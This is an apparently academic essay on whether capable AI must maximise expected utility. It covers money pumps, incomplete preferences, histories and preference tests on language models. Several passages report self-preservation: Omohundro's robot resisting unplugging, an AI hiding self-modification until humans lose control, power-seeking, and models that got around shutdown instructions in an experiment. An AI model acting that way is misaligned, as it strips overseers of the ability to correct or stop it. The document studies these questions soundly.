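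A time-inconsistent agent doesn't have to change its own preferences like this. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that it can't be content with its future self's different choices, because its current utility function ranks those choices lower. This shows that on Monday the agent wants its Tuesday self to wait, but it would gain just as much from a contract that made the 16 unavailable as from changing its Tuesday self's preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy accept this, and include it among six reasons why an AI might not rewrite its utility function. The AI's creators might also have made such changes impossible, or the AI might dislike the change for its own sake, have more urgent things to do, or hide its ability to change itself until humans no longer controlled it. Finally, because of relativity, a copy of the AI that travelled near the speed of light would measure less time since the change,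 and could return with different priorities.

An agent does gain an advantage by changing its preferences instead of binding itself. A contract covers only the situations the agent foresaw when making it, while new weights apply to every choice it later faces. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AI could bind itself more broadly by making its future self less intelligent or less well informed, so that this self would defer to the original plan. But that might lead to bad decisions, and it wouldn't work if the future self faced too many situations for the plan to cover. Self-modification therefore makes most sense for an agent that can change itself easily and safely and expects many choices it can't foresee. A very capable AI might be such an agent, but this depends on its circumstances and doesn't follow from its having time-inconsistent preferences.

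The agent must also realise that it has a problem. A naive agent sees no reason to change or bind itself, because it already expects to carry out its plans. And an agent's goals may give it little reason to make a lasting repair. At step 1, the agent with the two-step horizon has a reason to control what it does at step 2, but it doesn't care what happens afterwards. If it fixed its weights at step 1, it would care about nothing after step 2.

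Present bias can even lead an agent to postpone the repair. Suppose that an AI, like the woman with the $100 claim, gives the future a weight of 0.6, and that rewriting its preferences would reduce its utility by 5 units. Today it counts the same loss tomorrow as only 3 units. If it thinks a day's delay would do less than 2 units of harm, it will plan to make the change tomorrow. It may never make the change unless it foresees that it will reason the same way tomorrow.

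## Do coherence arguments show that capable AI will maximise expected utility?

Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will protect their utility functions assumes that they will have utility functions. He expects them to because he thinks an agent without one wastes its resources. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page on an online reference site, repeats his example of someone who wastes a lot of money on taxis because their preferences among three cities form a cycle. The page extends the argument to any behaviour that doesn't fit a consistent ranking, and suggests that "the agent must be executing dominated strategies".

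### From wasteful trades to expected utility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, gives a longer version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one of his examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade.

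Alice gave 4 apples for each orange she got, but accepted only 2 or 3 apples for each orange she traded away. No single exchange rate makes all three trades worthwhile. If one did, no trade would have reduced the value of her fruit at that rate, so she couldn't have ended up with fewer apples and no more oranges. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent either trades as if it gave each good a consistent value, or gives up something it could have kept.

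He makes a similar argument about gambles, using a version of Allais's puzzle. Suppose someone prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A switch selects between the first two options and starts on the certain $1 million. The payout depends on a coin toss. Heads pays nothing, and tails pays whatever the switch selects. Before the toss, she has a 50% chance of $1 million and would prefer a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to the 90% chance of $5 million. If the coin lands tails, she prefers the certain $1 million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back.

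Like the standard money pump, this fails if she looks ahead, or if she moves the switch once and resolves to leave it there.

The argument about AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently capable AI agents will be representable as maximising expected utility.

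Yudkowsky's own conclusion is slightly weaker. He says probabilities and utilities are the obvious way to describe an advanced machine intelligence "if we couldn't see it visibly running around in circles".

People who worry about AI care about this conclusion because of what they expect utility maximisers to do. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, describes a robot whose utility depends only on how many games of chess it wins against good players. If someone unplugs it, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to stop them even without a fear of death or an instinct to survive. It has a similar reason to stop anyone from making it play checkers instead. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in advanced AI systems of any design unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

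### What the theorems prove

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems that people cite as proof that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies. He objected that no theorem establishes this.

| Theorem | What it shows | Why it doesn't establish the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | It has nothing to do with losses |
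| Savage's, and Bolker and Jeffrey's | Similar results that don't take the agent's probabilities as given | They have nothing to do with losses either |
| Dutch book theorems | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns only beliefs |
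| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule out no circumstance | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

A LessWrong reviewer of Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* rightly complains that critics usually attack von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which Yudkowsky never mentions. Yudkowsky says the real argument for expected utility is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. But this theorem can't show that an agent must have complete preferences, because it assumes that the agent does. Yudkowsky also admits in a footnote that his examples are "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

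Omohundro tried to supply the missing proof in 2007. He claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities, without assuming the axioms. Thornley finds two gaps in the derivation. Omohundro ignores continuity, and he assumes that an agent without cyclic preferences can rank all its options. Such an agent can't rank them all if it can't compare some of them.

Gustafsson's money pumps are the best candidates for filling these gaps, since he offers one for every axiom. However, they depend on assumptions about how a rational agent makes plans, so they don't prove what every agent will do. Gustafsson also assumes completeness when arguing for the other three axioms. If an AI can have incomplete preferences without losing anything, those arguments don't show that it must satisfy the other three.

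### Options that the agent can't compare

An agent that has to choose between two options may still be unable to compare them, which is different from being indifferent between them. Thornley tells the two apart by making one option slightly better. If you are indifferent between two piles of ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to one of them will make you prefer it. Suppose instead that you must choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and prefer neither. Adding a dollar to the egg might still leave you with no preference. In that case you are unable to compare the egg and the album, rather than indifferent between them, and Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

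You prefer the egg with a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), but have no preference between the album (B) and either of them. No utility function can represent these preferences. If options had the same utility whenever you had no preference between them, A+ and B would have the same utility, and so would B and A. A+ would then have the same utility as A, although you prefer A+.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 how such preferences could lead to a loss. Suppose you start with A+, which is an egg and a dollar, and a dealer offers you B for it. You don't prefer A+ to B, so you might accept. The dealer then offers you A, the egg alone, for B. You don't prefer B to A, so you might accept again. If you accept both trades, you end up with only the egg, although you could have kept the dollar too.

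But your preferences don't force you to make either trade. The job candidate preferred what each trade would bring him, whereas you could refuse either trade without giving up anything you prefer. Thornley therefore proposes that you should never choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. Once you have given up A+ for B, you may not take A, because A is worse than A+. You keep B, and the dealer can't take your dollar.

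Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent from every money pump meant to show that preferences must be complete, and never makes it act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can work backwards from them. Suppose it can take X now or wait for a choice between Y and Z. It will wait only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires it to take Z. This would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, both Y and Z would be worse than X, so the agent would not have waited.

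The rule breaks Gustafsson's principle that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, because whether you may take A depends on whether you once turned down A+. If the principle is correct, the rule may be irrational. But the argument about AI is a prediction, and an agent that breaks the principle in this way loses nothing, so we would need some other reason to expect a capable AI to follow the principle.

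The coherence argument is therefore much stronger against cycles than against incomplete preferences. The candidate with cyclic preferences could escape the upfront pump by sticking to a plan, but he then had to choose contract A over C, although he preferred C. An agent with incomplete preferences can escape without acting against its preferences, by choosing one way when it has no preference.

### Would the agent complete its own preferences?

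In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences miss trades that would have helped them. Wentworth had once defended such agents by modelling them as committees whose members each maximise utility and can each veto a trade. He pointed out that nobody can money-pump such a committee, but he now thinks its members would do better to sign a contract that gives the committee complete preferences.

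In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both of them prefer the new one. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. As a committee, they have the same preferences as the owner of the egg, with mushroom as A, pepperoni as A+ and anchovy as B. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If both give up these vetoes, the committee ranks pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom.

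Whether both gain from this depends on which offers they expect. Suppose there is a 25% chance that they will have a mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy, and a 75% chance that they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. (These chances are invented.)

| Contract | Chance of mushroom | Chance of anchovy | Chance of pepperoni | David's average utility | John's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
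| None | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John gives up his, and David draws lots with a one in three chance of giving up his | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.5 |

David would reject the contract in the second row because he would lose too much anchovy. The contract in the third row keeps the chance of anchovy the same and replaces mushroom with pepperoni, so both men gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a suitable lottery exists whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. They conclude that such agents have an incentive to complete their preferences, by contract or by changing themselves.

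Thornley replied that the committee loses because of its veto rule, not because its preferences are incomplete. The rule makes it consider each trade as if no others would follow. Suppose it has mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, then swap anchovy for pepperoni. If it can foresee both swaps, it will make them, because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. If it can't, it won't get the pepperoni, but it also won't know that it could have, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

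Wentworth answered that real agents often look ahead without knowing exactly what they will be offered. Suppose that if the committee accepts anchovy, there is a 50% chance that someone will then offer it pepperoni. In Thornley's view, the committee is choosing between mushroom and a lottery between anchovy and pepperoni. If it prefers the lottery, the committee will take it, and if it has no preference, it makes no mistake by keeping the mushroom.

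Another participant in the discussion thought that keeping the mushroom must be a mistake. If the offer comes, the committee could have had pepperoni, which it prefers, and if it doesn't, the committee could have had anchovy, which it doesn't consider worse. On this view, the committee should prefer the lottery. Thornley rejects this principle because it leads to cycles. A cycle arises with three lotteries over the egg, the egg with a dollar and the album, in which each of the three cases is equally likely.

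| Lottery | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | A | B | A+ |
| M | A+ | A | B |
| N | B | A+ | A |

M's prize is better than L's in case 1, and you can't compare their prizes in the other two cases, so the principle requires you to prefer M to L. It also requires you to prefer N to M because of case 2, and L to N because of case 3. Yet all three lotteries give you the same chance of each prize. Someone who defends complete preferences because they avoid inconsistency can't easily use a principle that creates this cycle.

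Wentworth and Lorell have a better case if something other than the agent determines its preferences. They admit their committee is oddly inconsistent, since it plans ahead when it signs the contract but not when it trades. They suggest the committee might instead represent a short-sighted agent whose preferences come from a designer, evolution or an AI's training process. A designer who knows which trades are likely may well do better by filling in the gaps in the agent's preferences.

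Thornley accepts that this can happen, but it depends on the offers. Suppose the designer has to decide whether a short-sighted agent will pick A or B. Whichever option the designer chooses, there is a 50% chance that the agent could have had something better than that option by picking the other. Even when completing the agent's preferences would help, the designer could teach it to look ahead instead. This argument is also a prediction about what designers and training processes will do, whereas the original argument was that a capable agent would see for itself that it had to maximise expected utility.

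Thornley also admits a weakness in his position. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to keep this preference, since without it the agent might choose Y. An agent that can't compare X and Y has no such reason to keep its preferences incomplete. If it comes to prefer X, it will choose X, which it never considered worse. Following Thornley's rule may also lead the agent to act as if it had some of the missing preferences, because every option it turns down limits what it will accept later. So incomplete preferences need not leave an agent worse off, but they might not stay incomplete.

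### Reasons to become consistent

Even where inconsistency leads to a loss, the agent may have no reason to change. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, considers someone who pays a penny to trade her way round a cycle of pizzas and ends up with the one she started with. We say she lost a penny for nothing, but she preferred the result of every trade, and Grace asks why she should give more weight to the lost penny than to the improvements.

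Grace also considers someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. He would swap $2 for an apple, then the apple for $1. By his own standards he would lose nothing, because he considers both trades fair. If he also thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, he implicitly values the loaf at both one apple and two apples. Grace suspects that such contradictions spread until he is implicitly indifferent between a great many things. He could then say that becoming more consistent would be better, but he could say the same of becoming less consistent.

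One answer is that he presumably prefers $2 to $1 when he compares them directly. This preference gives him a reason to avoid the trades, but his other attitudes still favour them, and consistency alone doesn't determine which he should give up. People usually settle this easily because they care more about how much money they end up with than about each swap. Grace agrees that people seem to become more consistent over time. She wants an explanation for this, so that we can tell whether it would also apply to an alien kind of mind such as AI. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that the argument doesn't apply to something that has no preferences its own choices could frustrate.

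Selection could make AI agents more consistent even if they have no reason of their own to change. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, suggests that competition may weed out exploitable agents, as some economists argue markets do. He adds that developers commonly train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward. But he warns that an agent trained this way often doesn't adopt the reward as its own goal, especially in situations unlike its training. A consistent reward therefore doesn't guarantee consistent preferences.

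Training may also favour complete preferences for reasons unrelated to money pumps. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe how developers ask people to pick the better of two answers from a language model, and use their choices to teach it what people want. The people usually can't say that the answers are incomparable. If they pick at random in such cases, they will sometimes contradict themselves, and the system will model them as less rational than they are. A system trained on such data might learn to rank everything, whether or not that is useful, because no answers in the data are marked as incomparable.

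Adam Bales, another critic of the coherence argument, asks in the title of a paper, *Will AI avoid exploitation?* The premise that capable AI agents won't follow dominated strategies is less secure than it sounds. An exploitable agent may never receive the offers that would make it lose, just as people seldom do. But AI systems are more exposed than people, because someone with access to a copy of a system could privately try millions of offers on it, find a series that works, and then use it on every other copy. Developers would then have a strong reason to fix the fault, but the quickest fix might be to make the system refuse such offers, which wouldn't give it a utility function.

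### The cost of full consistency

Levine thinks a serious drawback of the expected-utility model is that it assumes unlimited computing power. Whenever an expected-utility maximiser learns something, it has to update its beliefs exactly. It also has to find the best of all the courses of action open to it. If it can take any of 10 actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion sequences every second would need about 3,000 years to check them all, even if nothing were uncertain.

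Limited agents can still avoid cycles. A program that gives each option a fixed score and picks the highest will have transitive preferences, however crude its scores are. But it can't account for all the consequences of every option, so it may notice different consequences when the same plan is described differently, and score the plan differently as a result. Removing all such differences could take more effort than it is worth, in which case an agent that cares about results would have good reason to leave some of them alone.

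Levine discusses an alternative model from neuroscience for agents with limited computing power. The agent in this model uses only beliefs simple enough to work with, and represents its goal as a probability distribution over what it would like to observe. When choosing actions, it adds a bonus for the information it expects to gain. An ideal utility maximiser values information only for the better decisions it will lead to, and has to work out that value by planning. The bonus replaces this planning and takes less computation. Without the bonus, the agent's method of choosing actions would be equivalent to maximising an expected utility.

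Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that if a powerful AI's mistakes are too subtle for us to notice, it will still look coherent to us, so we may as well treat it as coherent. This is reasonable advice for someone playing chess against a much better program, who can't tell which of its moves are bad and so should expect all of them to be good. However, we may be able to test an AI much more thoroughly than a chess opponent, by asking it the same question in thousands of different ways. The absence of visible mistakes also doesn't suggest that the AI's preferences are complete, because an agent that follows Thornley's rule may make no mistakes for us to notice.

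### Power and shutdown

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is sceptical of the coherence argument, but he still assumes that AI agents maximise expected utility so that he can ask whether they would then seek power. He imagines an agent with a utility function picked at random, by a process that favours no outcome over another, and counts the agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes.

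He proves that if one situation gives the agent every option another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. Survival roughly meets this condition, because a surviving agent can usually do nothing and so bring about whatever would have followed its destruction. This supports Omohundro's story about the chess robot, provided the robot maximises expected utility.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases we often can't predict what the agent will do from its power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

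| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule one out | Expected utility if it can make one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and the other wants to secure the one good outcome. We can't say which kind of power an agent will choose unless we know something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every situation an agent might face in a way that predicts its choices.

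His results are more worrying for an AI that has a good chance of controlling nearly everything. Both agents in the table would want the ability to bring about any outcome they liked, and might take large risks to get it. If future AI agents exist among many others of similar strength, seeking power will usually be risky and will mean giving up other things they want, so we can predict much less.

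Benavoli and colleagues summarise two results by Thornley on the problem of shutting agents down. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, while one that prefers the button pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

Thornley hopes to avoid this with incomplete preferences. Suppose an AI can't compare being shut down today with being shut down next month, but among plans that end on the same day, it prefers those that get more work done. It would still have a reason to work well, but it wouldn't give up anything to change when it is shut down. If capable agents must have complete preferences, however, they will not keep this design.

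Benavoli and colleagues propose another solution, in which obeying a shutdown instruction takes absolute priority over every other task. If obedience were worth 1,000 units of utility, the AI would disobey for a task worth 1,001, but under absolute priority no task is valuable enough to make it disobey. These preferences violate the continuity axiom, so an agent with them would not be an expected-utility maximiser either.

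An AI can also resist shutdown without being an expected-utility maximiser. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and co-authors in which language models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, were given a series of tasks and learned that they would be shut down before completing them. Some of them sometimes rewrote or got around the shutdown instructions to finish the tasks. To do this, a model only needs to put finishing its task ahead of the instruction on that occasion, and it doesn't need a consistent ranking of everything else.

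## Can any AI behaviour be described as maximising some utility function?

The language models that got around their shutdown instructions may have had no consistent ranking of their options. Even so, a theorist can write down a utility function that fits everything they did. To do this, she ranks whole histories instead of options. A history is a complete record of what happens and what the agent does, from beginning to end. She gives a history h the number

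U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the agent would take at that point, and 0 otherwise.

Whatever the agent does, it produces a history with utility 1. No history has higher utility, so the agent maximises utility. Chance doesn't change this, because if a die roll decides what happens next, the agent's response to each result still produces a history with utility 1, and its expected utility is therefore 1. (If the agent tosses a coin to decide what to do, we can count the toss as one of the things that happen to it.) The same construction works for a robot that only twitches, and for Alice, who traded away three of her apples for nothing.

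Economists have a version of this result. Zambrano (2005) shows that if we see only a person's sequence of actions, and know nothing about her payoffs or beliefs, any sequence is consistent with her maximising utility over time.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the construction to criticise the coherence argument. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, we can't predict anything about what a capable AI will do from the fact that it maximises one. In particular, according to AI Impacts' account of his reasoning, we can't infer that the AI will pursue goals, because behaviour with no goal is also coherent.

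This matters for predictions about shutdown. Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to resist being unplugged. Suppose the twitching robot ignores someone reaching for its plug. A history in which it twitches, ignores the hand and is unplugged has a utility of 1, the same as a history in which nobody touches it. So it has no reason to resist, although it maximises utility as perfectly as the chess robot does.

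The construction also makes the first premise of the coherence argument vacuous. That premise is about agents we can't represent as maximising expected utility, and there are no such agents if we may rank histories.

A program that stores cyclic preferences among A, B and C still has them when its behaviour is described this way, because the constructed utility function assigns numbers only to the program's possible complete histories.

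### An agent that likes moving

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined the dispute in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). His example is an agent that travels from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, paying $50 for each leg. Yudkowsky treats this kind of journey as plainly incoherent, but the agent might just like travelling.

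Suppose one traveller values each trip at $80 and doesn't mind which city she ends up in. Another cares only about her final city and her money. Let f, j and b be the dollar values the second traveller puts on ending up in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley.

| Trips | Final city | Fares | Value to the one who likes travelling | Value to the one who cares about city and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
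| 0 | San Francisco | $0 | 0 | f |
| 1 | San Jose | $50 | 30 | j − 50 |
| 2 | Berkeley | $100 | 60 | b − 100 |
| 3 | San Francisco | $150 | 90 | f − 150 |

The traveller in the last column should never go all the way round, because f − 150 is less than f whatever f is. The woman who likes travelling should, because she gains $30 on every trip. Both women have utility functions, but only that of the woman who likes travelling depends on the route.

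Her function is much more useful than one made of 1s and 0s, although both rank histories. Hers implies that she will stay at home if the fare rises to $90. The function made of 1s and 0s implies nothing about a $90 fare until we know what she would do at that price, and then it only restates what we already know.

We could also tell the woman who likes travelling apart from one whose preferences among the three cities really are cyclic. While both are at home in Chicago, we give each a voucher for a weekend in San Francisco. We then offer to exchange it, for a small fee each time, for one in San Jose, then Berkeley, then San Francisco again. The woman with cyclic preferences pays for all three exchanges, but the woman who likes travelling pays for none, because exchanging vouchers involves no travel.

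### The likeness to a shift in demand

Economists who call every inconsistent choice a shift in demand defend the utility model in much the same way. They keep the options fixed and let the ranking change, saying that Joe's customers wanted oranges more on Friday than on Monday. The construction for AI uses a single ranking but changes the options from cities to entire journeys. In both cases, no two choices have to fit the same ranking of the same options, so they can't conflict.

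Maurice's cycle disappeared when we split staying at home into two options. Ranking histories splits every option according to everything that came before it, without requiring, as Broome does, that the difference be one it is reasonable to care about. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a philosophical discussion of people's goals, describes a similar problem. If whatever someone pursues counts as having had priority all along, requiring her goals to be consistent rules nothing out.

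The likeness does not extend to economists' tests of demand theory, because economists fix the goods and prices in advance. They count an apple in week 1 as the same good as an apple in week 2, use the prices to work out what else the shopper could have bought, and assume that her tastes stay the same throughout the record. She can then fail the test, as the buyer of apples and pears did, and Afriat's theorem gives the exact condition for passing. Even a claimed shift in her tastes can be checked, since we can find out whether Friday was hot. But the utility function made of 1s and 0s is constructed from the agent's behaviour alone, so nothing else we could learn about the agent would count for or against it.

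These two moves also have opposite aims. Mises, Block and Barnett appealed to changes of mind to defend people against the charge of irrationality, while Shah appeals to histories to attack a prediction. He points out that "it will maximise some utility function" predicts nothing without further assumptions, since it is true even of a twitching robot, whether or not it wants to twitch. Defenders of the coherence argument can answer as a demand theorist would, by saying in advance what an AI's options are and which differences between them count.

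### Restrictions that rule something out

We could say that the AI has preferences over states of the world, meaning snapshots of everything at one moment. Circling between cities would then be a mistake. Suppose a day is always worth 3 in San Francisco, 5 in San Jose and 4 in Berkeley. An agent that moves to the next city every day averages 4 a day, minus fares, while one that settles in San Jose gets 5 a day and pays no more fares. Other fixed values wouldn't make circling better than staying in the best city, because the average of three numbers is never greater than the largest.

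Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires utility to attach to states, and he thinks that restricting it to states excludes some sensible aims. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world could show whether she had succeeded, because the evidence about earlier readers might have been lost or forged. Shah suggested to him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Ngo adds that most people at least sometimes follow moral rules, which often concern how we bring about an outcome as well as the outcome itself.

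Nor do states ever quite recur. When the traveller gets back to San Francisco she is older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip, so strictly speaking she has arrived somewhere new and there is no cycle. With people, we ignore such details. If someone turns down an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, Ngo would call her inconsistent, even though the second time she has the memory of refusing. But nothing in the theorems prevents an AI from caring a great deal about a detail that we would ignore. For a computer the difficulty is especially plain, because a log of its past actions is part of the present state of the world, and a utility function that reads the log can reward any history it likes. (Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident that his definitions were useful, though he stood by the thrust of the argument.)

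*A simple toy coherence theorem* takes a stricter approach by assigning value only to the state at a fixed final time, in a setting without chance. Suppose a program ends in state A from one starting position when it could have ended in B, and ends in B from another when it could have ended in A. It can be maximising utility only if A and B have equal value. This constrains behaviour only if we also rule out a utility function that gives every final state the same value, because any behaviour would maximise it.

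A restriction on resources is closer to Yudkowsky's examples. Alice's trades count as a loss because we assume that she wants fruit. An agent needn't value a resource for its own sake, as long as the resource can be exchanged for other things the agent wants. If the traveller wants money only for what it buys, and trips aren't among the things she wants, then spending $150 to return to where she started is a loss. The restriction allows any ultimate aim, including one about histories, such as the thousand years of readers, and forbids only wasting resources in pursuit of it.

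A third restriction is that the utility function must be short. Among 100 options there are 4,950 pairs, so listing which option the agent picks from each pair takes 4,950 yes-or-no entries. If its choices are transitive, we need only record the order of the 100 options, which takes about 525. If it always picks the cheapest option, one sentence is enough, given the prices. The function made of 1s and 0s is no shorter than a full description of what the agent does, because we need that description to write it down. Requiring shortness allows for the musician and the woman who likes travelling, whom the restriction to states excludes, so it seems the better way to separate goals from lists of behaviour. Its weakness is that a function can be short in one language and long in another.

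Finally, we can require the function to be stable across contexts, meaning that if we infer it from an agent's choices in some situations, it must predict the agent's choices in others. This restriction does the most to make the claim testable, but it is also the one that a theorem about consistency at a single moment is least able to provide.

### What training and selection would supply

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that an argument can show that some behaviour is more likely without ruling any behaviour out. An incoherent agent may reform itself, its designers may prefer a more coherent one, or it may lose out to competitors. So even if every behaviour is coherent under some utility function, these pressures could still push AI systems towards pursuing goals.

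*Agency and Coherence* describes a hypothetical population of things that copy themselves and have random reflexes. Some of them turn A into B, B into C, and C back into A. Suppose this cycle uses a tenth of the energy that a replicator would otherwise spend on copying itself, so that it leaves nine copies for every ten that a rival leaves. After 50 generations, it will have about one descendant for every 200 of the rival's. This selection pressure is strong, but it acts only on cycles that the environment sets off and that use up resources, so a replicator that never meets B can keep a useless reflex about it forever.

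Training can work in the same way. Developers often score an AI agent on whether it completes a task, such as getting software to pass its tests. If the agent has 50 steps and uses 30 of them to make and undo changes, it will finish fewer tasks and earn less reward, so training will tend to remove the habit. This is the best answer to the objection that an AI might simply enjoy going in circles. However, the argument is about how developers train AI, and it would be about as strong if nobody had ever proved a coherence theorem.

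How strongly training pushes agents to care only about results depends on what developers reward. If developers score only the end result, they favour agents that care about results and waste few steps. But they may also want an agent that asks permission before it deletes files, or that doesn't lie even when a lie would complete the task. An agent that has learned to care about these things has, as its developers intended, preferences about histories, which include how a result was reached.

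Training is less likely to produce a short utility function that holds in every context. The reward rule may be short, but as Levine warned, an agent needn't adopt it as its goal, and a large collection of habits may score just as well. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* suggests that intelligent systems have "values" in the sense of context-dependent influences on their decisions, rather than one fixed utility function over states. It labels this low-confidence speculation, and offers as evidence that a fixed function predicts the behaviour of people and animals badly.

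Proponents also reply that twitching robots don't matter. An AI that changes the world on a large scale will have to acquire money, energy or computing power and use them well, because it will change less if it squanders most of what it gets. On this view, we needn't show that every capable agent obeys the restriction on resources, because the ones worth worrying about will obey it.

I think this reply largely succeeds, but it defends a smaller claim than the original.

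An agent could use money efficiently and still lack complete preferences, since following Thornley's rule costs it nothing. We also can't infer from its efficiency what it will finally do with the money. Waste matters less as an agent grows richer. One with a billion dollars can pay $150 for a pointless round trip every day and hardly notice.

### Preferences that change with the prompt

A language model's choices can depend on context, including its prompt, the text that a developer or user gives it. Suppose a model chooses a brief report over a thorough one when its prompt says it works for a shop's customers, but chooses the thorough one when its prompt says it works for researchers. We could describe the model as having one utility function that takes the context as an input and assigns higher utility to brief reports for customers and to thorough ones for researchers. We could also describe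 it as two agents, one that prefers brief reports and one that prefers thorough ones, where the prompt determines which one acts.

Both descriptions fit the choices so far. They come apart when we ask the model, under one prompt, about reports for the other readers.

| Prompt | Report in question | Choice if there is one function | Choice if there are two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for researchers | For customers | Brief | Thorough |
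| Works for customers | For researchers | Thorough | Brief |

A model with one function is like Strotz with his birthday champagne, while two agents are like a present-biased person, whose earlier self may give something up to bind the later one. We could also test for this difference by giving the model access to a settings file that fixes the length of all future reports while it is working for researchers. If it has one function, it will leave the file alone, because it expects to choose well for customers later. If it is two agents, the one working for researchers has a reason to set the length to "thorough", and the other has a reason to change it back.

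Several agents might share control instead of taking turns. *Does human choice have to be transitive in order to be rational/consistent?*, a question on an online forum, asks whether a cycle in one person's preferences could be an "internal voting cycle", like those that arise when groups vote. Nurmi's three criteria for choosing a university work like three such voters. If the prompt puts one agent with transitive preferences in charge, as the day of the week did for Jim's adviser, the model's choices will be transitive as long as the prompt stays the same. But if the agents vote, a cycle can appear under a single prompt.

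Neither description predicts much about a new prompt unless it includes a rule that connects contexts, such as "give readers as much detail as they can use". Without a rule, a utility function that covers 1,000 prompts is just 1,000 rankings, and so is a list of 1,000 agents. The description predicts even less if the exact wording of the prompt may matter. A long conversation with a language model is a record of what has happened and what the model has done, so a utility function that may depend on every word of it is again a utility function over histories.

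Some features of a prompt are not worth caring about, such as which of two options comes first. If such a feature affects a model's choices, it may be better to assume one steady utility function and a bias. Suppose A is worth 6, B is worth 5 and C is worth 1, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 2. The model will pick whichever of A and B comes first, but it will pick A over C in either order. A separate utility function for each order could also fit these choices, but it would fit just as well if the order changed the model's choice between A and C but not its choice between A and B.

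## How consistent are the preferences of current AI models?

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, in any order and any wording, which nobody can do with a person. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, questioned 23 models about 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". A model saw two descriptions, labelled A and B, and had to reply with the letter of the one it preferred. (A model "prefers" an option here if it chooses it more often. Whether it feels anything is a separate question.)

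Models often favour whichever option comes first or second, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. They then looked for utilities that would fit these answers. In their formula, the utility of each option x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μₓ, with a variance of σₓ². The chance that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

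where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. If the averages are 1 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, this gives Φ(0.5), or about 69%.

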